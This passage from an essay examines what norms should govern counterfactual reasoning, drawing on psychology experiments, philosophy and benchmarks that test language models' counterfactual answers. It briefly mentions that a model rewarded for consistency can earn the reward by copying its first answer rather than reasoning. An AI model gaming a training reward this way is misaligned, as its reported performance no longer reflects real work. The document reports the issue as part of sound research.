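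The researchers doubted that people could reliably state their own principles, so they looked at how people criticised others. Participants read about John and Robert, who had given different answers about such a sentence, and penalised the one who had defended his answer less well. The researchers then held each participant to the standard she had applied to John and Robert.

Most of the 261 people in the first experiment took "if A, C" to require that A be a reason for C. In another experiment, the researchers tested the inference from "A and C" to "if A, C". People who care only about the probability of C given A should accept it, because if A and C are both true, C is true on the supposition of A. But both groups mostly rejected it, about as often as they rejected the plainly invalid inference from A to "A and C". Rejecting it is consistent for people who require A to be a reason for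 C, but an apparent error for the others. The others may have held their interpretation less firmly, or been influenced by the odd sentences they had seen earlier.

The result is relevant to counterfactuals because Stalnaker's and Pearl's theories both validate the inference from "A and C" to "if A, C". On Stalnaker's theory, if A is true, the closest A-world is the actual one, so "if A, C" is true whenever A and C are. Someone who rejects the inference may have noticed that a good explanation needs more than two true statements, or may have mistaken a strange assertion for a false one. The experiment narrows down what each person is committed to, but it leaves open whether Stalnaker and Pearl are right.

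### Woodward's functional approach

The philosopher James Woodward proposes a way to use evidence about people without letting majority opinion decide the norm. In *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, a summary of his 2021 book, he says he thinks we should judge causal reasoning by how well it serves our goals. One of the most important goals is to find relationships that we can use to change things. It is useful to know that the alarm disturbs the neighbours if we can disturb them less by silencing it. If two events merely occur together, changing one will not change the other.

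Woodward's norms are directive in Elqayam and Evans's sense. He contrasts them with theories that philosophers defend for fitting our intuitions about cases. Even if Lewis's theory matched all our intuitions about counterfactuals, we could still ask why anyone should reason that way. On Woodward's approach, we would have to answer by identifying something that doing so helps us do.

Evidence about people then works as a clue. If people reason successfully in a way that a norm forbids, the norm may be missing a distinction that matters for their success. Woodward's example is Patricia Cheng's theory of causal power, which vindicated some patterns in people's judgments that researchers had dismissed as irrational. An obvious measure of a cause's strength is how much it raises the probability of its effect. Cheng divides this increase by the probability that the effect would have been absent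 without the cause:

Causal power = (P(effect with cause) − P(effect without cause)) / (1 − P(effect without cause))

Here are two imaginary treatments:

| | Recovery without treatment | Recovery with treatment | Increase | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Treatment 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 |

Judging treatment 1 to be stronger can be reasonable even though both treatments raise the recovery rate by the same amount. If neither treatment ever prevents a recovery, treatment 1 cures half of the patients who would otherwise have stayed ill, and treatment 2 cures a tenth of them.

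The distinction is useful for prediction. Suppose that 40 per cent of the patients at another hospital recover without treatment, and that treatment 1 would again cure half of the rest. Then 70 per cent would recover with it (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Adding the original increase of 10 percentage points would give 50 per cent. People's ratings may have pointed theorists to this distinction, but only evidence about the patients at the new hospital can show that the treatment will work equally well there.

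"Invariance" is Woodward's term for a relationship's ability to hold when conditions change. *Causation, from a human point of view* (Manola and Psillos, 2023) describes his example of Larry, a being who knows everything about the causal structure of the world. Humans need to look for invariant relationships, but Larry doesn't, because he can calculate what will happen from first principles. An ideal reasoner who has unlimited computing power but lacks some facts still needs to know which relationships will hold in places she hasn't observed, so the example doesn't show that Woodward's norms apply only to limited reasoners.

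### Can a norm taken from practice criticise practice?

Manola and Psillos, in their review of Woodward, worry that norms drawn from how people reason may depend too much on that reasoning to judge it. They acknowledge that Woodward is careful about this. He writes that the fact that people reason in a certain way doesn't by itself make that reasoning correct, and that empirical results are not in themselves evidence for a normative theory. They think his norms are independent of how people reason only because he assumes that human causal thinking is useful for achieving certain goals.

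Researchers can test that assumption, at least one habit at a time, by comparing how well people with different habits predict outcomes or control a machine. If they find no difference, the fact that a habit is widespread does little to support it. Many of the experiments on counterfactuals recorded only people's verdicts and didn't measure how well those people succeeded at anything.

Fischer (2023), in *James Woodward*, objects that some of our firmest judgments don't seem to help with control. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's hits it first, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Nearly everyone says Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's didn't. But someone who wanted to save the bottle would have needed to stop both throws, so the distinction would be of little use to them. Fischer asks whether Woodward should therefore say the distinction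 has no value, or even that we should stop drawing it.

Fischer thinks the distinction matters because only Suzy is responsible for breaking the bottle. He compares causal reasoning to a Swiss Army knife, which does several jobs fairly well and none perfectly. Making it the best possible screwdriver would be a mistake if it could then no longer open bottles. Woodward's approach can include the goal of assigning responsibility, since Manola and Psillos report that he connects it with judgments about particular causes. But adding goals makes the approach less demanding, and if a defender can invent a new one whenever a habit fails to serve the old ones, no habit will ever count as a mistake. We should therefore specify the goal before checking how well the habit serves it.

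### Reflective equilibrium and rational analysis

Goodman, who raised the problem of cotenable facts, also proposed a popular method for justifying norms, now called reflective equilibrium. We start with general principles and judgments about particular cases. Where they conflict, we revise whichever we are less willing to keep, until they fit together. Lewis's ranking of miracles came from a similar process. He chose his priorities to fit clear cases such as Nixon's button, and the difficult cases later raised doubts about them.

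In rational analysis, an approach associated with the psychologist John Anderson, a researcher works out what behaviour would best serve a goal in a particular environment, and then checks whether people behave that way. In Oaksford and Chater's rational analysis of the selection task, the goal is to learn whether the rule holds, and the relevant feature of the environment is that vowels and even numbers are rare.

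Someone could reach reflective equilibrium with a consistent set of mistaken judgments. The method also takes a lot of time and thought, so Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues consider it better suited to academic work than to experiments with untrained people. But it does let us criticise someone by her own standards, even when nobody has agreed on a goal.

Rational analysis offers an independent check on judgments about reasoning, because a method that seems reasonable may still fail to achieve its goal. But the check depends on how well the analysis describes the goal and the environment. A researcher who adjusts these descriptions until people's behaviour counts as optimal has explained the behaviour without justifying it. Elqayam and Evans accept rational analysis when researchers use it to find which system helps people reach a goal. They object when Oaksford and Chater use probability theory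 to justify everyday reasoning and also use everyday reasoning to support probability theory.

A commenter on *Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals* (2017), a forum post about suppositions that contradict mathematics, combined parts of both methods. The commenter argued that we want a theory of counterfactuals so that we can use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and choose between them. They thought we may use human reasoning to check the theory, because we have no other kind, though this biases us towards theories that suit us. But the aim, they said, is to understand *why* a method leads to good outcomes, and they suspected that the best method would depend heavily on the environment.

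This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't avoid the circularity that Chris Leong described, since the claim that one method would lead to better outcomes than another is itself counterfactual. A participant in a related online discussion, *I think there is “machinery that underlies counterfactual reasoning”*, pointed out a more practical difficulty. Anyone who studies human thinking in order to reason better, rather than just to copy people, has to tell which of its processes are good reasoning and which are biases. Four findings about counterfactuals show how hard this can be.

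### Backtracking

When people imagine that an event had been different, they often infer that its causes would have been different too. They may be confusing evidence with influence, and so fail to see that changing an effect doesn't change its causes. Or they may assume that the event turned out differently through its usual causes, and correctly infer what those causes would have been. Lucas and Kemp's suggestion about conversation is a version of the second explanation, since a listener may look for an interpretation that makes the question worth asking.

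The evidence mostly suggests that people who backtrack understand the supposition differently from the researchers, rather than that they confuse evidence with influence. People backtracked less when researchers said that something had prevented the event, or that a component had "failed". If they couldn't tell evidence from influence, they would have had no reason to respond to those words. Crupi and Girotto would call this data mismatch, because the researcher has translated the supposition as an intervention and the participant has understood something else.

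People's answers therefore give us a reason to look for a second legitimate kind of supposition, and we can accept it because it is useful. The engineer who wanted to know what a quiet morning would have been like had good reason to backtrack. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals doesn't cover his question, so here human practice does seem to reveal something the norm lacked. The newer theories of backtracking would be worth having even if only a few people reasoned that way.

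Backtracking is still a mistake when the question is about an intervention. Someone who wants to stop a neighbour from frying bacon shouldn't expect taking the battery out of the alarm to work. In the rocketship experiment, about a tenth of participants did not say that component A would still operate if something prevented B from operating. Some may have misread the question, but even if they understood it, their answers are no reason to revise Pearl's theory.

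### Partial stability

In Lucas and Kemp's model, the compromise between what actually happened and what usually happens is part of the inference, and the stability s controls it. In the rival model by Rehder and colleagues, the reasoner's answer is a compromise because her random walk away from the actual world stops early, rather than because she applies a rule for compromising.

A simplified random walk shows why it is so hard to tell these explanations apart. Suppose there is just one background factor, U. At each step, the reasoner has a probability r of replacing its current value with a fresh draw from its usual probabilities. After n steps, the probability that she has never replaced it is (1 − r)ⁿ. If she has replaced it at least once, only the usual probabilities matter. So the value she ends with, U′, has this distribution:

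P(U′ | U) = (1 − r)ⁿ × δ(U) + (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) × P(U′)

This is Lucas and Kemp's formula, with s = (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.1, six steps give an s of 0.53, the value that best fitted their experiments. Thirteen steps give about 0.25, close to the median of 0.264 among the students Rehder and colleagues tested.

The walk that Rehder and colleagues propose moves through combinations of several factors, so it doesn't reduce exactly to this formula. But the two models fitted the students' judgments almost equally well. We therefore can't determine from the judgments alone whether partial stability is part of people's competence (the method they are trying to follow) or results from a limit on how much they can compute. Some of the apparent stability might also come from people avoiding extreme answers, which they did even when they knew nothing about the actual mouse.

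Even if the compromise comes from stopping early, we can't find the norm by removing the random walk's limits. An ideal reasoner who followed the walk without stopping would eventually forget the actual world. Asked about a particular morning when someone cooked bacon, she would answer as if she knew only how often people cook it.

Even if the compromise is part of people's competence, it could still be a bad method. Lucas and Kemp interpret s as a measure of how much the world would have changed after splitting from ours, and on that interpretation partial stability is sometimes reasonable. Suppose someone had moved the alarm to another room a month ago. A reasoner shouldn't be certain that the person would still have cooked bacon this morning, because plans can change in a month. But if someone had switched the alarm off while the bacon was already in the pan, she should still be certain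 that the person was cooking bacon.

A defensible norm would therefore let stability depend on the factor and on when the supposed change happens. Nothing makes a general value of 0.53 correct. Experiments could help explain the human compromise by giving some people less time to answer and by varying how changeable the background factors are. An effect of the time limit would suggest that people are limited in how much they can compute, and an effect of changeability would suggest that they are tracking something relevant, though both could be true.

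### The order of the questions

In experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues, people's answers about a device depended on which component they heard about first. The researchers suggest that people may consider only part of the device at a time, while Lucas and Kemp suggest that earlier questions may change what people think the later ones mean.

Letting the order of the questions affect the answers is hard to defend as a norm on either explanation. If people consider only part of the device, they save effort, which may be sensible for someone with limited memory. But the order gives no information about how the device works, so a reasoner who can consider the whole device at once has no reason to let the order affect her answer.

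If the order of the questions changes what people take a question to mean, they may be answering two different questions correctly. A good listener uses the conversation to work out what a speaker has in mind, but once she has settled on a supposition, the order should make no further difference. Researchers could compare the explanations by stating explicitly that someone had disabled B. If the effect disappeared, misunderstanding would be the likelier cause.

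Each participant saw the questions in only one order, so the experiment didn't show anyone giving two different answers to the same question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a helpful test for such cases in one study, calling a judgment a fallacy only if people could be brought to see that they had made an avoidable error. Someone who gave different answers in the two orders, and agreed that she had understood the question the same way both times, would presumably want to withdraw one of the answers.

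### Changing what was unusual

People who read about Mr Jones's fatal drive tended to imagine something normal in place of whatever was unusual about it. Kahneman and Miller attribute this to what an event calls to mind, and Byrne attributes it to how few possibilities people can consider at once. Neither explanation shows that the habit is useful, but Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's point about saving time gives one reason to think it is.

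There is also a good argument for using this habit to search for explanations. If a baker's bread has risen every morning for a year and doesn't rise on the day she tries a new yeast, she should consider the yeast before the oven. The oven was the same on all the mornings when the bread rose, so it is less likely to explain the failure.

The argument works less well for Mr Jones. Nothing in his story suggests that the road along the shore was more dangerous than his usual route, so avoiding it in future wouldn't have made him safer. The unusual route came to mind easily, but his family could have learned more from thinking about drivers on drugs. A search rule that is good in general can still lead people to an unhelpful fact in a particular case.

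Even when the search rule works well, it doesn't help evaluate the supposition it finds. Jones would have survived if he had taken his usual route, and he would also have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The second counterfactual is true even though no student in the experiment suggested that possibility. A theory of evaluation should evaluate a counterfactual the same way whether people think of it immediately or never.

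The distinction also affects what people should do with their "if only" thoughts. Participants recommended over $100,000 more for a man shot in a shop he rarely visited than for one shot in his usual shop. Their judgment of what he deserved was influenced by how easily they could imagine him going to his usual shop instead. They might have defended the difference if asked about both cases together. But that ease doesn't justify the difference, since his injuries were the same and participants thought a shooting equally unlikely in either shop.

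## Which standard should an AI system's counterfactual reasoning meet?

An AI system may evaluate a counterfactual to choose what to do, explain a decision, or answer someone's question. These purposes can require different answers to the same counterfactual.

Suppose a home assistant controls the ventilation and smoke alarm in a flat. This morning someone cooked bacon, the smoke set off the alarm, and the neighbours complained. What would have been the case if the alarm had been silent?

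An assistant deciding whether to mute the alarm on mornings like this one should imagine muting it, with bacon still in the pan and smoke still at the alarm. If the tenant wants to know why the alarm went off, the assistant should look for a change that she could make and would want to. With the extractor fan on, the alarm would have been silent and she would still have had her bacon. The alarm would also have been silent if she hadn't cooked, but that doesn't help her if she wants breakfast. If a visitor wonders what a morning with a silent alarm would have been like, he probably has an ordinary quiet morning in mind. In the bacon model, the probability that someone cooked on such a morning is about 0.47.

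| Purpose | Why the alarm is silent | Would someone have cooked bacon? | Would smoke have reached the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | The assistant muted it | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining to the tenant | The fan removed the smoke | Yes | No |
| Answering the visitor | Any of the usual reasons | Perhaps (0.47) | No |

The assistant can work out every row from the same equations, but what it supposes differs between rows. It therefore needs an accurate causal model for all three purposes and must know which purpose it is serving. For example, if it used the visitor's reading to choose an action, it would conclude that muting the alarm gets rid of the smoke.

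### What an agent must know to act well

An agent that chooses actions has to predict the effects of interventions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model.

In their set-up, the environment consists of variables that cause one another. The agent observes some of them and makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or shifting it by some amount, perhaps only with a certain probability. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Its regret is the gap between the best expected payoff and the one it achieves. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

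1. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff.
2. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate model. The errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.
3. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decisions after such changes.

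The first two theorems hold for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a program predicts whether a patient has an infection, and scores a point when it is right. We tell it that, with probability q, someone has already cured the patient. If the infection rate was p, the patient is now infected with probability (1 − q)p, so the program should predict "infected" as long as this is above one half. If it switches when q reaches 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. Next we tell it that doctors have vaccinated everyone, and it switches when q reaches one sixth, so p is now 0.6. We have learned from the program's predictions alone that vaccinating everyone would lower the infection rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

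The forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition behind the general result. To respond well to changes in the things that directly affect its payoff, an agent must know how those things depend on their causes, how those causes depend on theirs, and so on through the whole system.

The theorem shows only that a robust agent's decisions carry the same information as a causal diagram. The agent itself may not contain anything like one. Training also may not produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, no agent that learns only from them can be this robust. The required robustness is also extreme, since it covers changes to every variable in the environment.

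The theorems also don't cover decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, as most of a robot's actions do. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions of this kind.

A more important limit here is that the reconstructed model predicts the effects of interventions, which may not be enough to determine counterfactuals. No experiment could distinguish the two earlier equations for recovery, one in which the treatment did nothing and one in which it affected everyone. Under both, half of all patients recover with or without treatment, so an agent choosing treatments for new patients would do equally well whichever equation it believed. It could have no regret and still not know whether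 a particular patient would have recovered without treatment.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar limit for agents that act repeatedly. He considers an agent that bets on whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts, for every k from 0 to n. If the true probability is 0.7 and n is 10, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6. Subtracting a half from this count and dividing by n gives Nayebi's estimate of the probability, 0.65. The estimate improves as n grows. Unlike Richens and Everitt, he requires low regret only on average and allows the agent to choose at random.

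Nayebi shows that knowing the exact probability of every result of every action isn't generally enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The exception is an environment without chance, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

This gap matters little to an agent choosing its next action, since it only needs to predict what each option would do. (An agent that can predict its own choice has a further problem, because it must suppose that it takes options it can prove it won't take.) But counterfactuals can help an agent learn from experience. Suppose a drone has just flown through gusty wind. It can hold the gusts it met fixed and work out how a different turn would have changed its path, without having to predict the gusts, which would be hard.

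*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with models that predict how an observed sequence of events would have gone if the agent had acted differently but the random influences had been the same. In settings where the environment was harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions, these models were easier to learn than ordinary predictive models and led to better decisions.

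A record of what usually follows what is not enough to train such a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends, among other things, pairs of simulations that differ in the action but have the same hidden conditions. In a simulator, a designer can exactly repeat a condition such as a gust of wind, which is impossible outdoors.

### What people get from an explanation

Some AI systems explain their decisions with counterfactuals, such as "if you had asked for a lower amount, the bank would have approved your loan". A causal explanation of the same decision would be "the bank refused your loan because you asked for a high amount". Ruth Byrne, who studied which facts people change when they imagine alternatives, has also compared these two kinds of explanation.

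*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, by Celar and Byrne, describes four experiments with 731 participants. Some AI decisions were about a familiar subject, such as whether a person had drunk too much to drive, and others were about chemical safety, which most people know little about. Participants saw the information the system had received, its decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. They then tried to predict the system's decisions in new cases.

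Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations didn't make their predictions more accurate. When participants had to decide the new cases themselves, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones. Byrne found a similar gap between satisfaction and predictive accuracy in an earlier study with Greta Warren and Mark Keane, *Features of Explainability* (2022).

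An explanation can also improve people's understanding more than they realize. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting an AI system's decisions without reliably making them more confident. A developer who chooses explanations by how helpful people say they are may therefore choose the wrong ones. It would be better to test what people can do after hearing them.

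An explanation also has to be true of the system. The developer can test this by running the program again with a lower loan amount and seeing whether it approves the loan. But a counterfactual that is true of the program can still mislead people about the world. Suppose a lending program favors applicants with landlines because people with landlines repay their loans more often. "If you had had a landline, you would have got the loan" may then be true, even though installing a landline doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. A customer could easily take it as a claim about what makes people creditworthy, so the explanation should make clear that it is about how the program decides.

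### How benchmarks decide what is right

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers, so its designers have to choose a standard. Three benchmarks for language models show how much these choices differ:

| Benchmark | Typical question | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| CRASS (2022) | What would have happened if one event in a short description had been different? | The answer that people have validated |
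| CounterBench (2025) | Given these causal rules, would Y still have occurred without X? | The answer that follows from the rules |
| WhatIfBench (2026) | What if smartphones had never been widely adopted? | A well-supported explanation that meets a list of criteria |

CRASS is suitable for testing how a system answers ordinary questions, because people's agreement on an answer is good evidence of how a listener would understand the question. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what an intervention would do. If most people backtrack when they hear a question, a model that reasons about an intervention instead will lose marks even if its reasoning is correct.

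Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that advanced models already do very well on CRASS. They doubt this shows much, because most of its questions change a single fact in a simple situation. Real cases often involve several interacting events and unobserved causes.

Zhao and colleagues also describe how models judge causes, which is relevant because people's causal judgments are often a matter of degree. Models accurately choose the likelier cause or effect in a short passage, but they do much worse on CRAB, a benchmark that requires them to estimate how strongly one event contributed to another. Some GPT models infer causes where there are none, while Qwen models often fail to infer a cause even when the text gives enough evidence for one. These results don't directly compare models with people. To do that, researchers would have to give both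 the same questions and check, for example, whether both backtrack less when something has "prevented" an event.

CounterBench does not depend on popular opinion. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Better Think Thrice* that language models scored close to chance when the benchmark first appeared. The WhatIfBench team later tested six newer models on it, and they scored between 77 and 86 per cent, so the early results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

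CounterBench may not test counterfactual reasoning at all. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) object in *Executable Counterfactuals* that its questions give the reasoner all the relevant information. She can therefore skip the first of Pearl's three steps, change one value and calculate forwards. She is then predicting the effect of an intervention, even though the question contains the words "would have".

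### WhatIfBench

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wanted to test questions that have no single right answer. For example, if smartphones had never caught on, people might have relied on other portable devices, or the mobile internet might have spread more slowly. A good answer could develop either possibility.

The 220 questions were chosen from 611 candidates found on websites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and *xkcd What If*. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 combine the two. Each question has its own list of criteria, such as staying faithful to the supposition, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

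Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers in three steps:

1. It split each answer into separate claims and identified the causal links between them.
2. It decided whether the answer explicitly supported each link. The share of supported links is the process score.
3. It rated the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion for that question. The average, converted to a percentage, is the rubric score.

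The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores. Wang and colleagues also tested the same models on CounterBench and on IfQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that begin with a counterfactual assumption. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Process | Rubric | WhatIfBench final | CounterBench | IfQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 83.57 | 92.57 |
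| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 79.97 | 91.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 78.33 | 90.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 85.71 | 90.43 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 76.74 | 93.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 80.00 | 89.71 |

The best model depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-Max comes first on IfQA and last on CounterBench, although the IfQA scores are so close that their order means little. The WhatIfBench ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model ability. The benchmark may therefore partly measure general skill at writing detailed explanations rather than a separate skill at counterfactuals, though this is hard to tell from only six models.

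Four smaller models scored between 40.80 and 44.36. GPT-5.5 reached 67.25 when Wang and colleagues used a prompt designed for causal reasoning. With that prompt, its process score fell from 73 to 64 on science questions and rose from 57 to 68 on history and society. This reversal in the best model weakens their conclusion that history and society are harder for models. None of these scores show how newer models would do.

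To find out what went wrong, Wang and colleagues looked at the answers with a final score below 60. They used five labels, and an answer could have more than one:

| Problem with the answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Max | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts from the supposition | 14.5% | 30.3% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Missing or unsupported causal step | 49.3% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 66.5% |
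| Broken chain of consequences | 42.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Too little detail about mechanisms | 18.8% | 34.9% | 47.8% | 29.7% | 57.2% | 48.1% |
| Misses the question's criteria | 15.9% | 27.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 46.8% |

The most common problem for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. An answer might go straight from "no smartphones" to a large social change without explaining how the first would cause the second. The percentages cover only each model's weak answers, so they show how a model tends to fail but not how often it does.

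GPT-5.4, the judge, could favour the winning model because OpenAI made both. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5, the six models kept the same order and their final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. The final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between the human raters. Answers that merely restated the question received almost no points, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers made little difference to its scores.

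These checks show that the scoring is fairly consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong about what would have happened. For the process score, the judge checks whether an answer states a causal link clearly, not whether the link is real. An answer such as "Without smartphones, fewer people would have owned cameras, because phones made people want cameras" could pass, although the opposite is more plausible. The rubric score does penalise answers that ignore known constraints, but it depends partly on the judge's own view of what is plausible. If GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 learned the same mistaken history, both would mark down a model that got it right. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as measures of causal truth.

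The human raters graded the models' answers but didn't write any of their own, so we can't tell whether 64.62 per cent is better or worse than a well-informed person would do.

### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha and colleagues found a way to ask counterfactual questions whose answers anyone can check. They use short computer programs in which some number is hidden. One of their programs works like this:

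- It picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8 and receives a number x.
- If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and x × r otherwise.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program received 20 and returned 24. What would it have returned on the same run if it had received 10? The reasoner first has to infer that r was 4, the only value that gives 24. She then changes x to 10, keeps r at 4, and gets −6. In the interventional version of the question, she is given r at the start and only has to run the program.

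Some questions have several right answers. Suppose this program divided its result by 3 and returned only the remainder. If it received 20 and returned 0, r could have been 4 or 6. If it had received 16 instead, it would have returned 2 in one case and 0 in the other. A model gets full marks only for giving both answers. This is a good standard for an ideal reasoner too, because it requires her to report every answer consistent with the evidence instead of picking one.

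Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25 to 40 per cent less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones. The two versions use the same code, so the difference must come from having to infer the hidden number. These models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on programs with simple "if" statements. In one method, called supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions. In the other, reinforcement learning, it gets a reward only when its final set of answers is exactly right. These are the percentages of questions that each model answered completely correctly:

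| Model | Simple "if" programs | Longer "if" programs | Several hidden numbers | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar programs better than fine-tuning did. It also improved the models' answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, while fine-tuning didn't. But even after reinforcement learning, the 7B model generalised only weakly to the "while" questions, getting fewer than one in ten right.

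The answers come from running the code, so this benchmark tests correctness. Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the models' reasoning, partly on whether it inferred the hidden number, made the change and calculated the result in that order. These grades are less clearly a measure of good reasoning. Vashishtha and colleagues list trying every possible hidden value as a typical failure, but when r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8, trying all seven values and keeping those that fit is a good way to infer it.

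This benchmark tests whether an AI system can use a causal model, but not whether it has the right one. The system can read every causal rule in the code, so it can do well without knowing much about the world. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without treatment doesn't have the causal rules written out.

### Changing something and changing it back

Lin and colleagues propose a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key for the counterfactual questions. A language model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The model passes if its first and third answers match.

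Suppose the question is how many eggs there are in three boxes of six. The model changes the boxes to hold eight eggs each, then changes them back to six. Here are some ways it could answer:

| | Boxes of six | Boxes of eight | Back to six | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 18 | 24 | 18 | Yes |
| Adds instead of multiplying | 9 | 11 | 9 | Yes |
| Wrong only about the counterfactual | 18 | 50 | 18 | Yes |
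| Forgets to change the boxes back | 18 | 24 | 24 | No |

Lin and colleagues don't intend the result to depend on whether the original answer is right, because they want to separate causal reasoning from general accuracy. So they would accept the model that adds instead of multiplying. The model that answers 50 is a bigger problem. It gets the only counterfactual question wrong and still passes, because nobody checks the middle answer and the last question repeats the original one. The test therefore measures only a narrow kind of coherence.

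Lin and colleagues tried the test on six fairly small models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised answers. But a model could also fail the extra task of inventing a change and reversing it without having memorised anything. In some of the failures they examined, the model had reversed its change incorrectly. On CruxEval, a set of questions about short programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

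A coherence test can still help filter answers. Lin and colleagues had models try again until their first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on altered GSM8K problems, some of which contained an extra condition or irrelevant information. On the problems with irrelevant information, Qwen models did worse than usual when the prompt included worked examples but improved when it contained only instructions. On altered CruxEval problems, the filter helped Llama models and harmed the others. It made little or no difference on the original GSM8K problems.

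Lin and colleagues also rewarded consistency in training, but a model can earn that reward by copying its first answer into the third. They stopped training early to limit such copying, and they suggest asking the three questions separately when the risk is serious.

A stricter test of coherence would compare counterfactual answers with one another, for example by checking whether they obey the principle of composition. Suppose a model answers that, without the bacon, the alarm would have been silent and the neighbours would have slept. It should also answer that they would have slept if there had been no bacon and someone had disconnected the alarm. A model that represents alarms incorrectly could pass this test too. But nobody can rerun the last twenty years without smartphones, so for such questions researchers can test coherence more reliably than truth.
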